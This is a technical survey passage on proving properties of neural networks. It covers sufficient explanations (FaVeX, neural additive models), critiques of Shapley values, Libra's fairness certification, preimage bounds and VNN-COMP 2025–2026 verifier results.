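Successive tests in the deletion algorithm differ by only one input or a few. FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, therefore starts each proof from the neuron splits that worked in the previous test. It also looks for a counterexample near the point that came closest to changing the decision in that test, varying only the newly freed pixels. Like VeriX+, it tests groups of pixels first, but it switches to single pixels once a test of a single pixel has failed.

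The table compares FaVeX with the strategies of VeriX and VeriX+, all using the same verifier and pixel order. The times are averages over 100 images.

| ReLU neurons | Images and ε | Pixels kept | One at a time (VeriX) | Halving groups (VeriX+) | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs, 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
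| 100 | Traffic signs, 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

On large networks, the verifier often reaches its time limit without finding a proof or a counterexample. The deletion algorithm then has to keep the pixel it is testing, because it can't guarantee the decision without that pixel. On networks with 24,600 and 230,000 ReLU neurons, the standard method found no counterexamples, even after hours per image. It kept pixels only because the verifier ran out of time.

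De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of explanation, which separates pixels with a counterexample from undecided ones. An undecided pixel stays in the explanation but can vary in later tests, so the verifier can search a larger set of inputs for counterexamples.

| ReLU neurons | Images and ε | Pixels kept, standard | Time, standard | With a counterexample + undecided | Time, new |
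|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | MNIST, 0.25 | 248 | 2,690 s | 160 + 94 | 613 s |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 | 8,984 s | 210 + 252 | 1,151 s |
| 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 452 | 14,318 s | 207 + 249 | 4,447 s |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 | 25,487 s | 467 + 266 | 6,533 s |

The results for the largest network are averages over only three images. Both large networks had also been trained to make their decisions easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

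A counterexample in this scheme doesn't prove that a pixel is needed, since the undecided pixels were also free when the verifier found it. In the paper's example, a small network with nine inputs, the verifier proves that input 8 is unnecessary when input 7 is held, but finds a counterexample for input 8 when input 7 is undecided and free. The example doesn't satisfy the paper's formal definition, which requires that the verifier can't prove any remaining input unnecessary.

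### Networks with smallest explanations that we can find

The loan example was easy to solve because the losses added up. We could free the inputs in order of the loss each one can cause, smallest first, until the margin was used up. No other choice frees more inputs, because swapping a freed input for a held one can't reduce the total loss.

Neural additive models give each input its own small network and add up the outputs, so the inputs can't interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find the smallest set of inputs that fixes a decision. The program bounds the largest loss each input can cause, tightening the bounds only until it can sort the inputs. It then finds the cut-off in the sorted list by binary search, so the number of tests on the full model grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

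The comparison is with the deletion algorithm, which tries the least sensitive inputs first:

| Data | Smallest explanation | Time | Deletion algorithm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 inputs | 36 s | 16.3 inputs | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 inputs | 133 s | 3.8 inputs | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 inputs | 318 s | 9.5 inputs | 250 s |

On the credit data, the deletion algorithm already came very close to the smallest size with a good order. On the home-equity data, sorting took so long that the new method was slower.

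People usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the input. Although each small network has only one input, a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Narrow dips between the samples, like the spike we added to g, can break the guarantee.

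Additive models are less accurate on some problems because they leave out interactions between inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, allow components that depend on several inputs. They prove that finding a smallest explanation then becomes as hard as it is for general networks, even if the number of inputs per component is capped. Under standard assumptions, finding one would take exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case.

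One way around this works when the components overlap so little that they fall into small separate groups. The program can then treat each group as one component and still find a smallest explanation. On all nine datasets, these explanations were smaller than those of the deletion algorithm. On the home-equity data, for example, they contained 21% of the inputs instead of 55% or more, and took 12 minutes instead of about 50. The method was faster on seven of the nine datasets.

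For components that overlap more, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which each component may choose its own value for a free input, even one it shares with another component. In their example, one component contributes −2 when the shared input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and another contributes 3 and −2. The true sum is always 1, but with separate choices it can fall to −4. They deliberately accept this dependency problem because it makes the search easier. The explanations remain sufficient but can include unneeded inputs. The method was faster than the deletion algorithm on eight of the nine datasets, but its explanations were smaller on only four.

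### When Shapley values disagree

Marques-Silva and Huang argued in 2023 that Shapley values can mislead people, because they can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give a small classifier with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and four classes numbered 0 to 3:

| Input 2, input 3 | Class if input 1 is 0 | Class if input 1 is 1 |
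|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The point (1, 0, 0) has class 1. Fixing input 1 alone guarantees that class, so inputs 2 and 3 are irrelevant. If we average the class number over all values of the inputs that aren't fixed, the Shapley values of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are −1/24, −4/24 and −7/24. Input 1 has the score closest to zero, even though it is the only relevant input. Its contributions nearly cancel because fixing it first lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, while fixing it last raises the average from 0.5 to 1.

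This example is weak because it averages class numbers as if they were amounts, although they are only labels. If we instead score whether the class is 1, input 1 gets 1/2 and the others get zero, so the conflict disappears.

But the conflict doesn't always depend on such labels. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong ranking can occur for functions with only true-or-false values, however many inputs they have. Suppose a bank approves every existing customer, and approves a new customer only if they pass three checks. An applicant is new and has passed all three. The three checks are the only irreducible explanation of the approval, so being new is irrelevant. The Shapley values are about 0.23 for each check and −0.27 for being new, so the irrelevant input has the largest score in absolute value.

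The negative score is correct by its own definition, because the bank does treat new customers less favourably. A sufficient explanation omits this because it lists only the inputs that guarantee the decision. The example shows that a large Shapley value doesn't mean the decision depends on that input, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong.

Huang and Marques-Silva defend relevance by proving that an irrelevant input is never part of a change that overturns a decision, provided the change includes nothing unnecessary. The applicant would be rejected for failing one check, but not for being an existing customer. Relevance shows what could overturn the approval, but someone who suspects the bank of bias against new customers would learn more from the Shapley value.

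A score of zero for a relevant input is harder to defend. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists this among the possible failures, and it can happen when an input's contributions cancel exactly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common functions with this problem are, so these results don't show how often it occurs in trained networks.

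The critics have since argued that researchers can keep Shapley values if they change what the scores measure (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025, *The Explanation Game*). For example, we can give a set of inputs the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant input never changes that value, so the input scores zero. In the bank example, each check then gets 1/3, but the scores no longer show that the bank treats new customers less favourably.

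### What the guarantee depends on

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the input region. If x in g could vary only between 5 and 6, the output would never fall below 5, so the empty set would be a sufficient explanation. When Bassan and colleagues raised ε from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. The studies above used very different values of ε, so we can't compare the sizes of their explanations directly.

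A small ε also limits what an explanation means. In the 2025 experiments, ε was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, so each free pixel could change by only about 1% of the brightness range. Bassan and colleagues show a sign whose explanation contains the edges but not the interior, and conclude that the interior pixels are irrelevant. The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because it covers only faint changes to the interior and doesn't apply to a sign with a blank interior. Another irreducible explanation of the same decision might also include interior pixels.

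There is better evidence that the chosen pixels are meaningful. On traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay inside the area people had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors.

Larger regions include unrealistic combinations of values, such as people who have never married but are listed as husbands. Because the guarantee has to hold for these combinations too, an explanation may contain inputs that are needed only to rule out impossible cases. For example, if x + y were at least 10 in every real case, the output of g would never fall below 5 and neither input would be needed. A set that is sufficient for the whole box is still sufficient for the realistic cases inside it, though it may be larger than necessary.

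The size of the explanations is a more serious practical problem. On the largest digit network, they contained 452 of 784 pixels. A person learns little from a list of more than half the image, even if it is provably correct. De Palma and colleagues say the same of their standard explanations, and suggest looking mainly at the pixels with counterexamples. For one digit, these formed a small group that corresponded to a recognisable change of shape.

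Loose bounds account for part of this size. Suppose we want to guarantee that g is at least 5.5 at (6, 5). Holding x at 6 is enough, because the output is then 6 for every y. But plain interval arithmetic puts both x − y and y in [1, 5], which gives an output range of [2, 10]. Since 2 is below 5.5, the deletion algorithm can't remove y and returns {x, y}. With symbolic bounds, the two y terms cancel, the computed output is exactly 6, and the algorithm returns {x}.

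Bassan and colleagues used the same digit network and ε in each experiment and changed only how the program bounded the output, by merging neurons. When the merged network kept 10% of the neurons, the explanations had 507 pixels at the time limit. At 50% they had 286, because the bounds were tighter. At 90% they had 373, because each test took longer and the program had tried fewer pixels when time ran out. Changing the merged network's size during the run gave explanations of 204 pixels.

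## Can an input's effect be bounded over the whole input space?

A sufficient explanation covers only one decision. A bank that wants to know whether its network ever treats two applicants differently because of their age needs a statement about all possible applicants. Researchers in static analysis, who build tools that prove facts about a program without running it, studied this kind of question for ordinary programs before applying some of their methods to neural networks.

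### When does a program use an input?

Some programming errors make a program ignore part of its data without crashing. In *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, Urban and Müller (2018) describe a short program that should check whether a student has passed English, maths and science. Because of two wrong variable names, the program ignores the English and science results but still prints a plausible verdict.

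Urban and Müller call an input unused if, with the other inputs held fixed, every outcome that is possible with one value of the input is also possible with every other value. This definition allows for programs that make random choices or never stop. Urban (2025) explains in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* that the definition is simpler for trained networks, because they always stop and give one output for each input. A network's decision uses an input if two cases that differ only in that input lead to different decisions.

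An output range doesn't determine an input's effect, because this definition compares pairs of runs and the range only describes individual runs. For example, over our usual region, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], the functions −x and −(y + 7)/2 have the same output range, [−6, −4], but only the second depends on y.

A loose bound can even make an input look unused when it isn't. Plain interval arithmetic gives g the range [1, 10]. If all we know is that each input leads to some output in that range, every output seems possible for every y. Urban and Müller avoid this mistake by grouping runs by their outcome and asking which inputs lead to each one. Later tools turn this into a test:

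1. For each outcome, compute a set that contains every input leading to it.
2. Remove any condition on the input under study from each set.
3. Check whether the sets for different outcomes overlap.

If the sets don't overlap, the input is provably unused. This proof holds even if the sets are too large, because extra members can only create more overlaps.

### Counting outcomes and measuring their spread

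An input can affect the output a little or a lot. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024), in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, define two measures of this impact. Both hold the other inputs fixed, let one input vary, and then take the worst case over all settings of the others:

- Outcomes is the largest number of different outputs that changing the input can reach.
- Range is the largest difference between the highest and lowest of those outputs.

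Their example is a landing alarm that computes a risk level from 0 to 3:

| Angle of approach | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (badly aligned) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 (well aligned) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the angle reaches only two risk levels, but at speed 1 they are 3 apart. Changing the speed can reach three levels, but they are never more than 2 apart. Speed therefore has the greater impact according to Outcomes, while angle has the greater impact according to Range. Range is the better measure for someone worried about sudden large jumps in the alarm.

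The smear is an upper bound on Range. For g, Range is 2 for x and 1 for y, while Outcomes is infinite for both inputs because the output varies continuously.

### Working backwards from the output

To bound an input's impact without trying every case, Mazzucato and colleagues divide the possible outputs into groups called buckets. For each bucket, a backward analysis of the program computes a set that contains every input leading to that bucket. The tool then removes the condition on the input under study from each set and checks for overlaps, as in the test above. If the sets for several buckets overlap, changing that input might move the output from any of those buckets to any other, so the distance across all of them is an upper bound on Range. The number of these buckets bounds how many the output can reach.

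We can do this for g with the buckets [4, 5] and (5, 6]. Since y never exceeds 5, the output falls in the first bucket when x ≤ 5 and in the second when x > 5. Removing the condition on y leaves these two sets of inputs unchanged, and they don't overlap. Changing y alone therefore can't move the output between buckets, so the bound for y is the width of one bucket, 1. If we remove the condition on x instead, both sets contain every y, so the bound for x is 2, and both bounds are exact.

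The result depends on where we divide the outputs. With a boundary at 4.5 instead of 5, the inputs for the lower bucket have both x and y at most 4.5. When x is at most 4.5, changing y can move the output from one bucket to the other, so the bound for y rises to 2. This bound is still sound, but it no longer distinguishes y from x.

Mazzucato and colleagues prove that the bound is never too low if the buckets cover all outputs and each backward set contains every input that leads to its bucket. The bounds can still rank inputs in the wrong order. One of their test programs computes a traveller's share of a holiday's cost. We can work out the true values by hand from the limits they give for each input:

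| Input | Limits | True Range | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the flight | $50–1,000 | €874 | €1,709 |
| Number of friends sharing the flat | 2–10 | €800 | €999 |
| Total rent for the flat | €500–2,000 | €750 | €1,099 |

The bounds rank rent above the number of friends, although rent's true impact is smaller. In another test, the tool analysed a simplified version of a calculation from *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics article that politicians cited to support austerity. It correctly found that Norway's single observation had the largest impact on the average. The other countries' observations have less impact because they are first averaged with each other. But some figures in the paper's table are too low to be sound. A hand calculation shows that one British observation can move the result by 2.5 percentage points, while the table gives 2. This contradicts the theorem,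 so there may be a mistake in the table or the tool.

None of these programs is a neural network. Mazzucato and colleagues mention networks only as future work, and the applications listed for these measures in Urban's 2025 review are still ordinary programs, including a cryptographic library. Static-analysis work on networks has mostly tested only whether changing a given input can alter the decision.

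### How Libra checks a whole network

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) answers this question with a tool called Libra. The user marks one or more inputs as sensitive, such as age or race. The network is causally fair if changing only those inputs never changes the predicted class, anywhere in the input space.

In principle, the backward test alone is enough to settle this. Suppose a network denies credit to people over 60 who request more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. If we remove the condition on age, the denied set contains all amounts above 10,000 and the approved set contains all amounts. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so age can change the decision only for those amounts.

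As with splitting neurons, an exact backward analysis of n ReLU neurons may have to follow 2ⁿ cases. Libra reduces this work in three steps.

**A fast forward pass divides the input space.** Libra computes bounds on each neuron over a box of inputs. If only one class is possible in the box, the box is fair and needs no further analysis. If at most U neurons are unstable, Libra keeps the box for the backward analysis. Otherwise, it halves the box along a non-sensitive input and tries again. It never cuts along a sensitive input, because that could put two applicants who differ only in age into separate boxes, and Libra would then never compare them. Libra leaves out boxes that have reached the minimum width L and still have more than U unstable neurons.

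Different boxes often have the same neurons always on or always off. Libra groups boxes with similar patterns, so a single backward analysis can cover each group.

To find bias in each group, Libra works backward from each class, following both the active and inactive cases only for unstable neurons. It uses unions of polyhedra, which exactly represent the inputs for each class in a ReLU network. It then removes the conditions on the sensitive inputs and checks whether the regions for different classes overlap within each box.

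The paper's worked example is a credit network with four hidden neurons and two inputs, the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to [0, 1]. Urban and colleagues set U, the maximum number of unstable neurons, to 2 and L, the minimum box width, to 0.25. All four neurons are unstable over the whole space, so Libra splits the range of amounts in half. For amounts up to 0.5, three neurons are always on, which leaves few enough unstable neurons to meet the limit. Libra splits the upper half again. Between 0.5 and 0.75, two neurons are always on, which also meets the limit. Between 0.75 and 1, too many neurons are still unstable and the box has reached its minimum width, so Libra leaves it out.

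The two remaining boxes fit one pattern and need only one backward analysis. This analysis proves that the network is fair for amounts up to 0.5, and finds that age can change the decision for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, which make up 21% of the input space. Libra's result doesn't show whether the 25% it left out is fair or biased. According to Urban's later account of the same network, age matters for all amounts above about 0.53, or 47% of the space, so all of that 25% is biased.

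The percentage measures where a decision could change, which may be much more than the share of people who get an unusual decision. Suppose an output of g above 4.5 means approval, and y is sensitive. Whenever x is at most 4.5, some values of y lead to approval and others to rejection, so Libra would report bias in 25% of the box. But only 1/32 of the box is approved because y is high. The percentage also assumes that all inputs are equally likely unless the user supplies another distribution. Libra estimates it by drawing a box around each biased region, which can make it too high.

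### What Libra found

To test whether Libra could detect known bias, Urban and colleagues made a fair version of a German credit dataset. They kept the largest group of people and copied it for every other value of the sensitive feature, so no two records with different outcomes differed only in that feature. In a second version, they randomly gave bad credit ratings to people aged 60 or over who had requested more than €1,000. They trained eight networks on each version, each with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, and used Libra to analyse the entire input space.

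| Requested amount | Median bias, fair data | Median bias, biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | 0.19% of the space | 0.45% |
| More than €1,000 | 6.7% | 23.4% |

Libra clearly detected the added bias, and it also found bias in the networks trained on fair data. Measured as a share of each part of the space, the median bias in these networks was about 5% for requests of up to €1,000, which make up only 4% of the space, and 7% for larger requests. Urban and colleagues attribute this bias to the training process. A network has to give an answer even in parts of the space with no training records, and fair records don't constrain those answers.

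They also asked narrower questions about networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending. After they added racial bias to the data, the median share of the input space with racial bias among people under 25 rose from about 0.3% to 1%. Age could change the score for men in 6–7% of the space with either version of the data, although neither had added age bias. Libra also found "bias" with respect to the number of previous offences, which one would expect a risk score to use, so people still have to judge whether a dependence it finds is appropriate.

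The size of the analysed space affects running time more than the size of the network does. The table gives the results for networks trained on census data. "Small part" means a query that covers about 1% of the space, namely white people aged 53 or younger who work in the private sector.

| Hidden neurons | Whole space: share analysed | Time | Small part: share analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
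| 20 | 99.9% | 1.5 hours | 100% | 5 minutes |
| 80 | 61% | 10.4 hours | 99.3% | 4 minutes |
| 320 | 24% | 9.7 hours | 98.2% | 21 minutes |
| 1,280 | no result | over 13 hours | 98.7% | 3.5 hours |

The high figures for the small part are less informative than they look. For the three larger networks, no box in that query went past the forward pass to the backward analysis, so everything Libra analysed there lay in boxes where the network always gives the same class. Any change of class, and so any possible bias, is in the remaining 1–2%. A more useful figure for an audit would be the share of the space near the decision boundary that the tool has analysed.

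Tighter forward bounds can make the analysis much faster. On a Japanese credit dataset, Libra analysed the whole space in 6.2 hours using plain intervals and in 17 minutes using DeepPoly's linear bounds. Both runs allowed at most four unstable neurons per box. DeepPoly's bounds took more work per box, but the analysis was faster overall because Libra needed far fewer boxes.

### From fairness to stability

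The same test is useful for inputs unrelated to fairness. In a collaboration with Airbus, Urban used an improved version of Libra on a small network that predicts whether an aircraft risks overrunning the runway. The analysis proved that the prediction never changes when only the altitude at which the risk is measured varies within its expected range. Urban (2025) calls this property global prediction stability.

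The improvements came from combining several kinds of forward bound and from choosing cuts more carefully. With a minimum width of 0.5 and up to six unstable neurons, plain intervals covered 84.4% of the runway network's input space in 65 seconds. The combined bounds covered all of it in 2.1 seconds, and the better cuts reduced the time to 1.6 seconds. Urban still describes the method as limited to networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden neurons.

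*FairQuant* (2024) takes a similar approach, certifying that a network treats similar individuals alike and measuring to what extent it does. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds the guarantee into training, noting that a verifier can find bias but doesn't remove it. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead repairs an existing network. It looks for discriminatory instances, which are inputs whose predicted class would change if only their sensitive features changed.

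### Bounding the set of inputs behind an output

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to those outputs. Libra computes preimages exactly for the boxes it analyses, but this is impractical for larger networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing them exactly is #P-hard, like computing exact Shapley values. Researchers therefore compute an inner set, whose members all give the required output, and an outer set, which contains every input that does.

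In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) get both sets from the formulas that verifiers use to bound outputs. For the condition that g is at least 5, the true preimage is the half of the box where x is at least 5, plus the edge y = 5, which has no area.

- Neurify's lower formula, 5x/6 + y/6, is at least 5 on 30% of the box. The output is provably at least 5 there, so this is an inner set.
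- Its upper formula, 5x/6 + y/6 + 5/6, is at least 5 on 80% of the box. The output is provably below 5 everywhere else, so this is an outer set.

If we use a slope of 1 for the lower line instead, the lower formula becomes x and the inner set grows from 30% to the correct 50%. The program PREMAP2 tunes such slopes to make the inner set as large as possible. If the gap is still too wide, the program splits an unstable neuron, starting in the part of the space where the gap is largest. For g, one such split closes the gap.

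We can use inner sets to prove that the decision uses y, which we can't do with Libra's outer sets alone. Suppose we have an inner set for each of two classes, and they overlap after we remove the condition on y. Then, even if we don't know either preimage exactly, we know that some x leads to one class with one value of y and to the other class with another value.

PREMAP2 handles convolutional networks and was at least ten times faster than its predecessor on control tasks. On images partly covered by a sticker or a patch of light, it completed three times as many of the non-trivial cases as its predecessor within the time limit. The sets it produces are proven, but it estimates their sizes by sampling, with confidence intervals. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) makes the guarantee on the sets probabilistic too. It looks for a small collection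 of boxes or similar shapes that, with a stated probability, lie inside the preimage and cover a chosen share of it.

Björklund and colleagues also use preimages to compare how often a network gives a certain outcome to different groups of people. This is a different test from Libra's. A network that approved only men with high incomes and women with low incomes might approve half of each group and pass the comparison, even though changing an applicant's gender would reverse every decision. Conversely, a network that ignores gender can approve the two groups at very different rates.

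### Bounding changes in properties

The fairness test requires the decision to stay exactly the same. A Lipschitz constant is more flexible, since it allows the output to change in proportion to the input, but it compares raw numbers. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, combine the two ideas by comparing properties of the inputs with properties of the outputs:

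distance between the output properties ≤ k × distance between the input properties

Here k is a constant that must work for every pair of inputs. In one of their examples, a malware detector counts a suspicious pattern in a file and reports the count only to the nearest band of ten. Changing a few bytes should change the result by a limited amount, and reordering the bytes should not change it. The input property is therefore the file's content regardless of byte order, and the output property is the band.

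If two inputs have the same input property, the distance between their properties is zero, so the condition requires their outputs to have the same output property. We can therefore express independence from y by choosing the value of x as the input property. The function −x then meets the condition with k = 1, but no k works for g, because (4, 4) and (4, 5) have the same x but different outputs. If the output property is whether the output is at most 20, f meets the condition with k = 0, because this property is the same for every input.

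Urban's 2025 talk describes a related condition, in which inputs that share a property must have outputs within ε of each other. If that property is the value of x, the smallest ε that works for g is 1, which is the Range of y. Range, causal fairness and ordinary Lipschitz bounds can therefore be written in much the same form, with different choices of what to compare.

Campion and colleagues give rules for proving the new condition for a program from proofs about its individual commands. These proofs combine only under certain conditions. For example, when one command follows another, the output property of the first has to be compatible with the input property of the second. A ReLU network can be written as a program of assignments and tests, as in Libra, but the rules were designed for programs in general, and their bounds could be loose for a network with many layers.

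### Does independence from an input rule out a proxy?

A network that never receives an applicant's race automatically counts as independent of race under these tests, but it may still use the applicant's ZIP code as a proxy, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge. A first name can similarly serve as a proxy for gender. The predictions of Datta and colleagues' income classifier were still correlated with gender when gender was not an input.

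No analysis of the network alone can solve this problem, because whether x is a proxy for y depends on the applicants' data, which isn't part of the network. For example, the function −x is provably independent of y, while −(y + 7)/2 depends only on y. But if y equals 2x − 7 for every real applicant, the two functions give each applicant the same output, so people with a high y are no better off with the network certified as independent of y.

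Libra partly solves this problem, because the user can mark a suspected proxy as sensitive too. If the second input in the credit example were a ZIP code instead of an age, Libra would find the same bias. But the user has to know which inputs to suspect, and several harmless-looking inputs may reveal race only in combination. Marking all of them as sensitive requires the decision to stay the same however they vary together. If they include income or past repayments, hardly any useful credit network could pass.

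Removing the sensitive input can cause other problems. Urban and colleagues point out that if women are rare in the training data, a network may be less accurate for them whether or not it receives their gender. Sometimes the sensitive input is necessary, for example when a lender deliberately applies an age limit to large loans. A useful proof would then show that age matters only above the limit. Libra can check this by restricting the analysis to applicants below the limit.

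## How far do these analyses reach, from small networks to language models?

Libra analyses whole input spaces, but only for networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden neurons. Other verifiers can now prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though over smaller regions of the input space. These verifiers leave many cases unsettled for vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters, so parameter count is a poor predictor of what a verifier can prove. The verifiers can't yet handle a whole large language model.

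### What makes a network hard to bound

The number of parameters mainly determines how long one pass through the network takes. The number of passes depends more on how many neurons are unstable, which tends to grow with the input region, and on how many input ranges the verifier would have to split.

We can see the effect of unstable neurons by adding some to f with the altered weight, which computes −x on our usual region. Both of its neurons are always on, so CROWN's lines give the exact range, [−6, −4]. Let t = x + y − 8, which ranges from −3 to 3. Since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), we can replace the neuron x + y with

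8 + ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

The network still computes −x and has only one more neuron, but two of its neurons are now unstable. CROWN's range widens to [−15, 5]. The gradient interval in y goes from exactly zero to [−3, 3], so it no longer proves that y has no effect.

Splitting neurons into cases can recover such losses, but verification is NP-hard, so the number of cases probably has to grow exponentially in the worst case. As with Shapley values, verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For an input x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. Proving that the sum of all these terms never reaches zero therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution.

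### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with eight teams and 25 sets of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, with 13 tools and 30 sets.

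The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound and cutting planes, won both rounds. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then CROWN's bounds, without any splitting, settled 46%.

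The 94% isn't a success rate for networks in general. Almost a third of the cases come from one set of text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, all of which α,β-CROWN settled. The participants also propose many of the cases themselves, and sometimes leave out the easy ones. The results for individual sets are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Violated | Unsettled |
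|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
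| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The lattice networks and image generators have up to 68 million parameters but few inputs. VGG-16 has the most inputs, but some of its cases change only one pixel. The controller has only 275 parameters, yet PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the controller's 68 true properties. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

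The collision-avoidance results show how much verifiers have improved. The organisers allowed six hours for all 186 cases. In 2018, ReluVal needed more than 30 hours for property 2 alone, although on different hardware.

Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. For six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 6.6% and 14.3% of images for the two networks trained for changes of 2/255, but on about 1.3% for each of the two trained for 8/255. Verification was easier for the larger changes, probably because training for them had made the networks simpler. Those networks were also less accurate, at about 57% compared with 84% for the 2/255 networks.

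#### Properties that describe influence

Many competition properties require an image's class to stay the same when its pixels change slightly. Others concern limits on a power grid, the stability of a controller or the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some directly specify how an input should influence the output. For example, several networks that estimate the size of database results should give a larger estimate for a larger query. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the set that includes this requirement. In another set, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties of the collision-avoidance networks.

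One set of test cases comes close to a proven explanation of a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway. The network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two variables that stand for changes in the surroundings. Researchers approximated the network with several linear models, each for part of the input space, and asked whether the network's output always stays within a stated margin of the linear model's output. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving that the output stays within the margin in 59 and finding a violation in one.

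A linear model with a proven error margin gives influence scores that hold throughout a region. Suppose the output always stays within 0.1 of the model, and the model predicts that moving one input across its interval raises the output by 2. The actual rise is between 1.8 and 2.2, because the model may be off by 0.1 at each end. Eight common influence methods, including Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, have no such proven margin, although Zhang and colleagues point out in their position paper on attribution that we can also view these methods as fitting a simple model near an input.

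### Can we trust a reported proof?

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the program that implements it has a bug. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, 955 from a new tool called Agate, and none from PyRAT or Vibecheck. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

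The competition can't detect every false proof. Nobody knows the right answer to most cases in advance, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points. But the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" could have received the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers in other sets. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are a more cautious estimate of what verifiers can prove for these transformers.

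A good competition record can be misleading, because a tool can earn one with an unsound method. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for the extremes, then reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found violate it. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. SobolBox still earned credit for 204 answers that a property holds, and it received only two penalties in the whole competition.

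Some cases test soundness more directly. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while the simple tool's attack found none. The organisers also know the answers to the logic puzzles, because they build each puzzle either with a solution or without one.

#### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and the verifier may add them in a different order from the software that runs the network.

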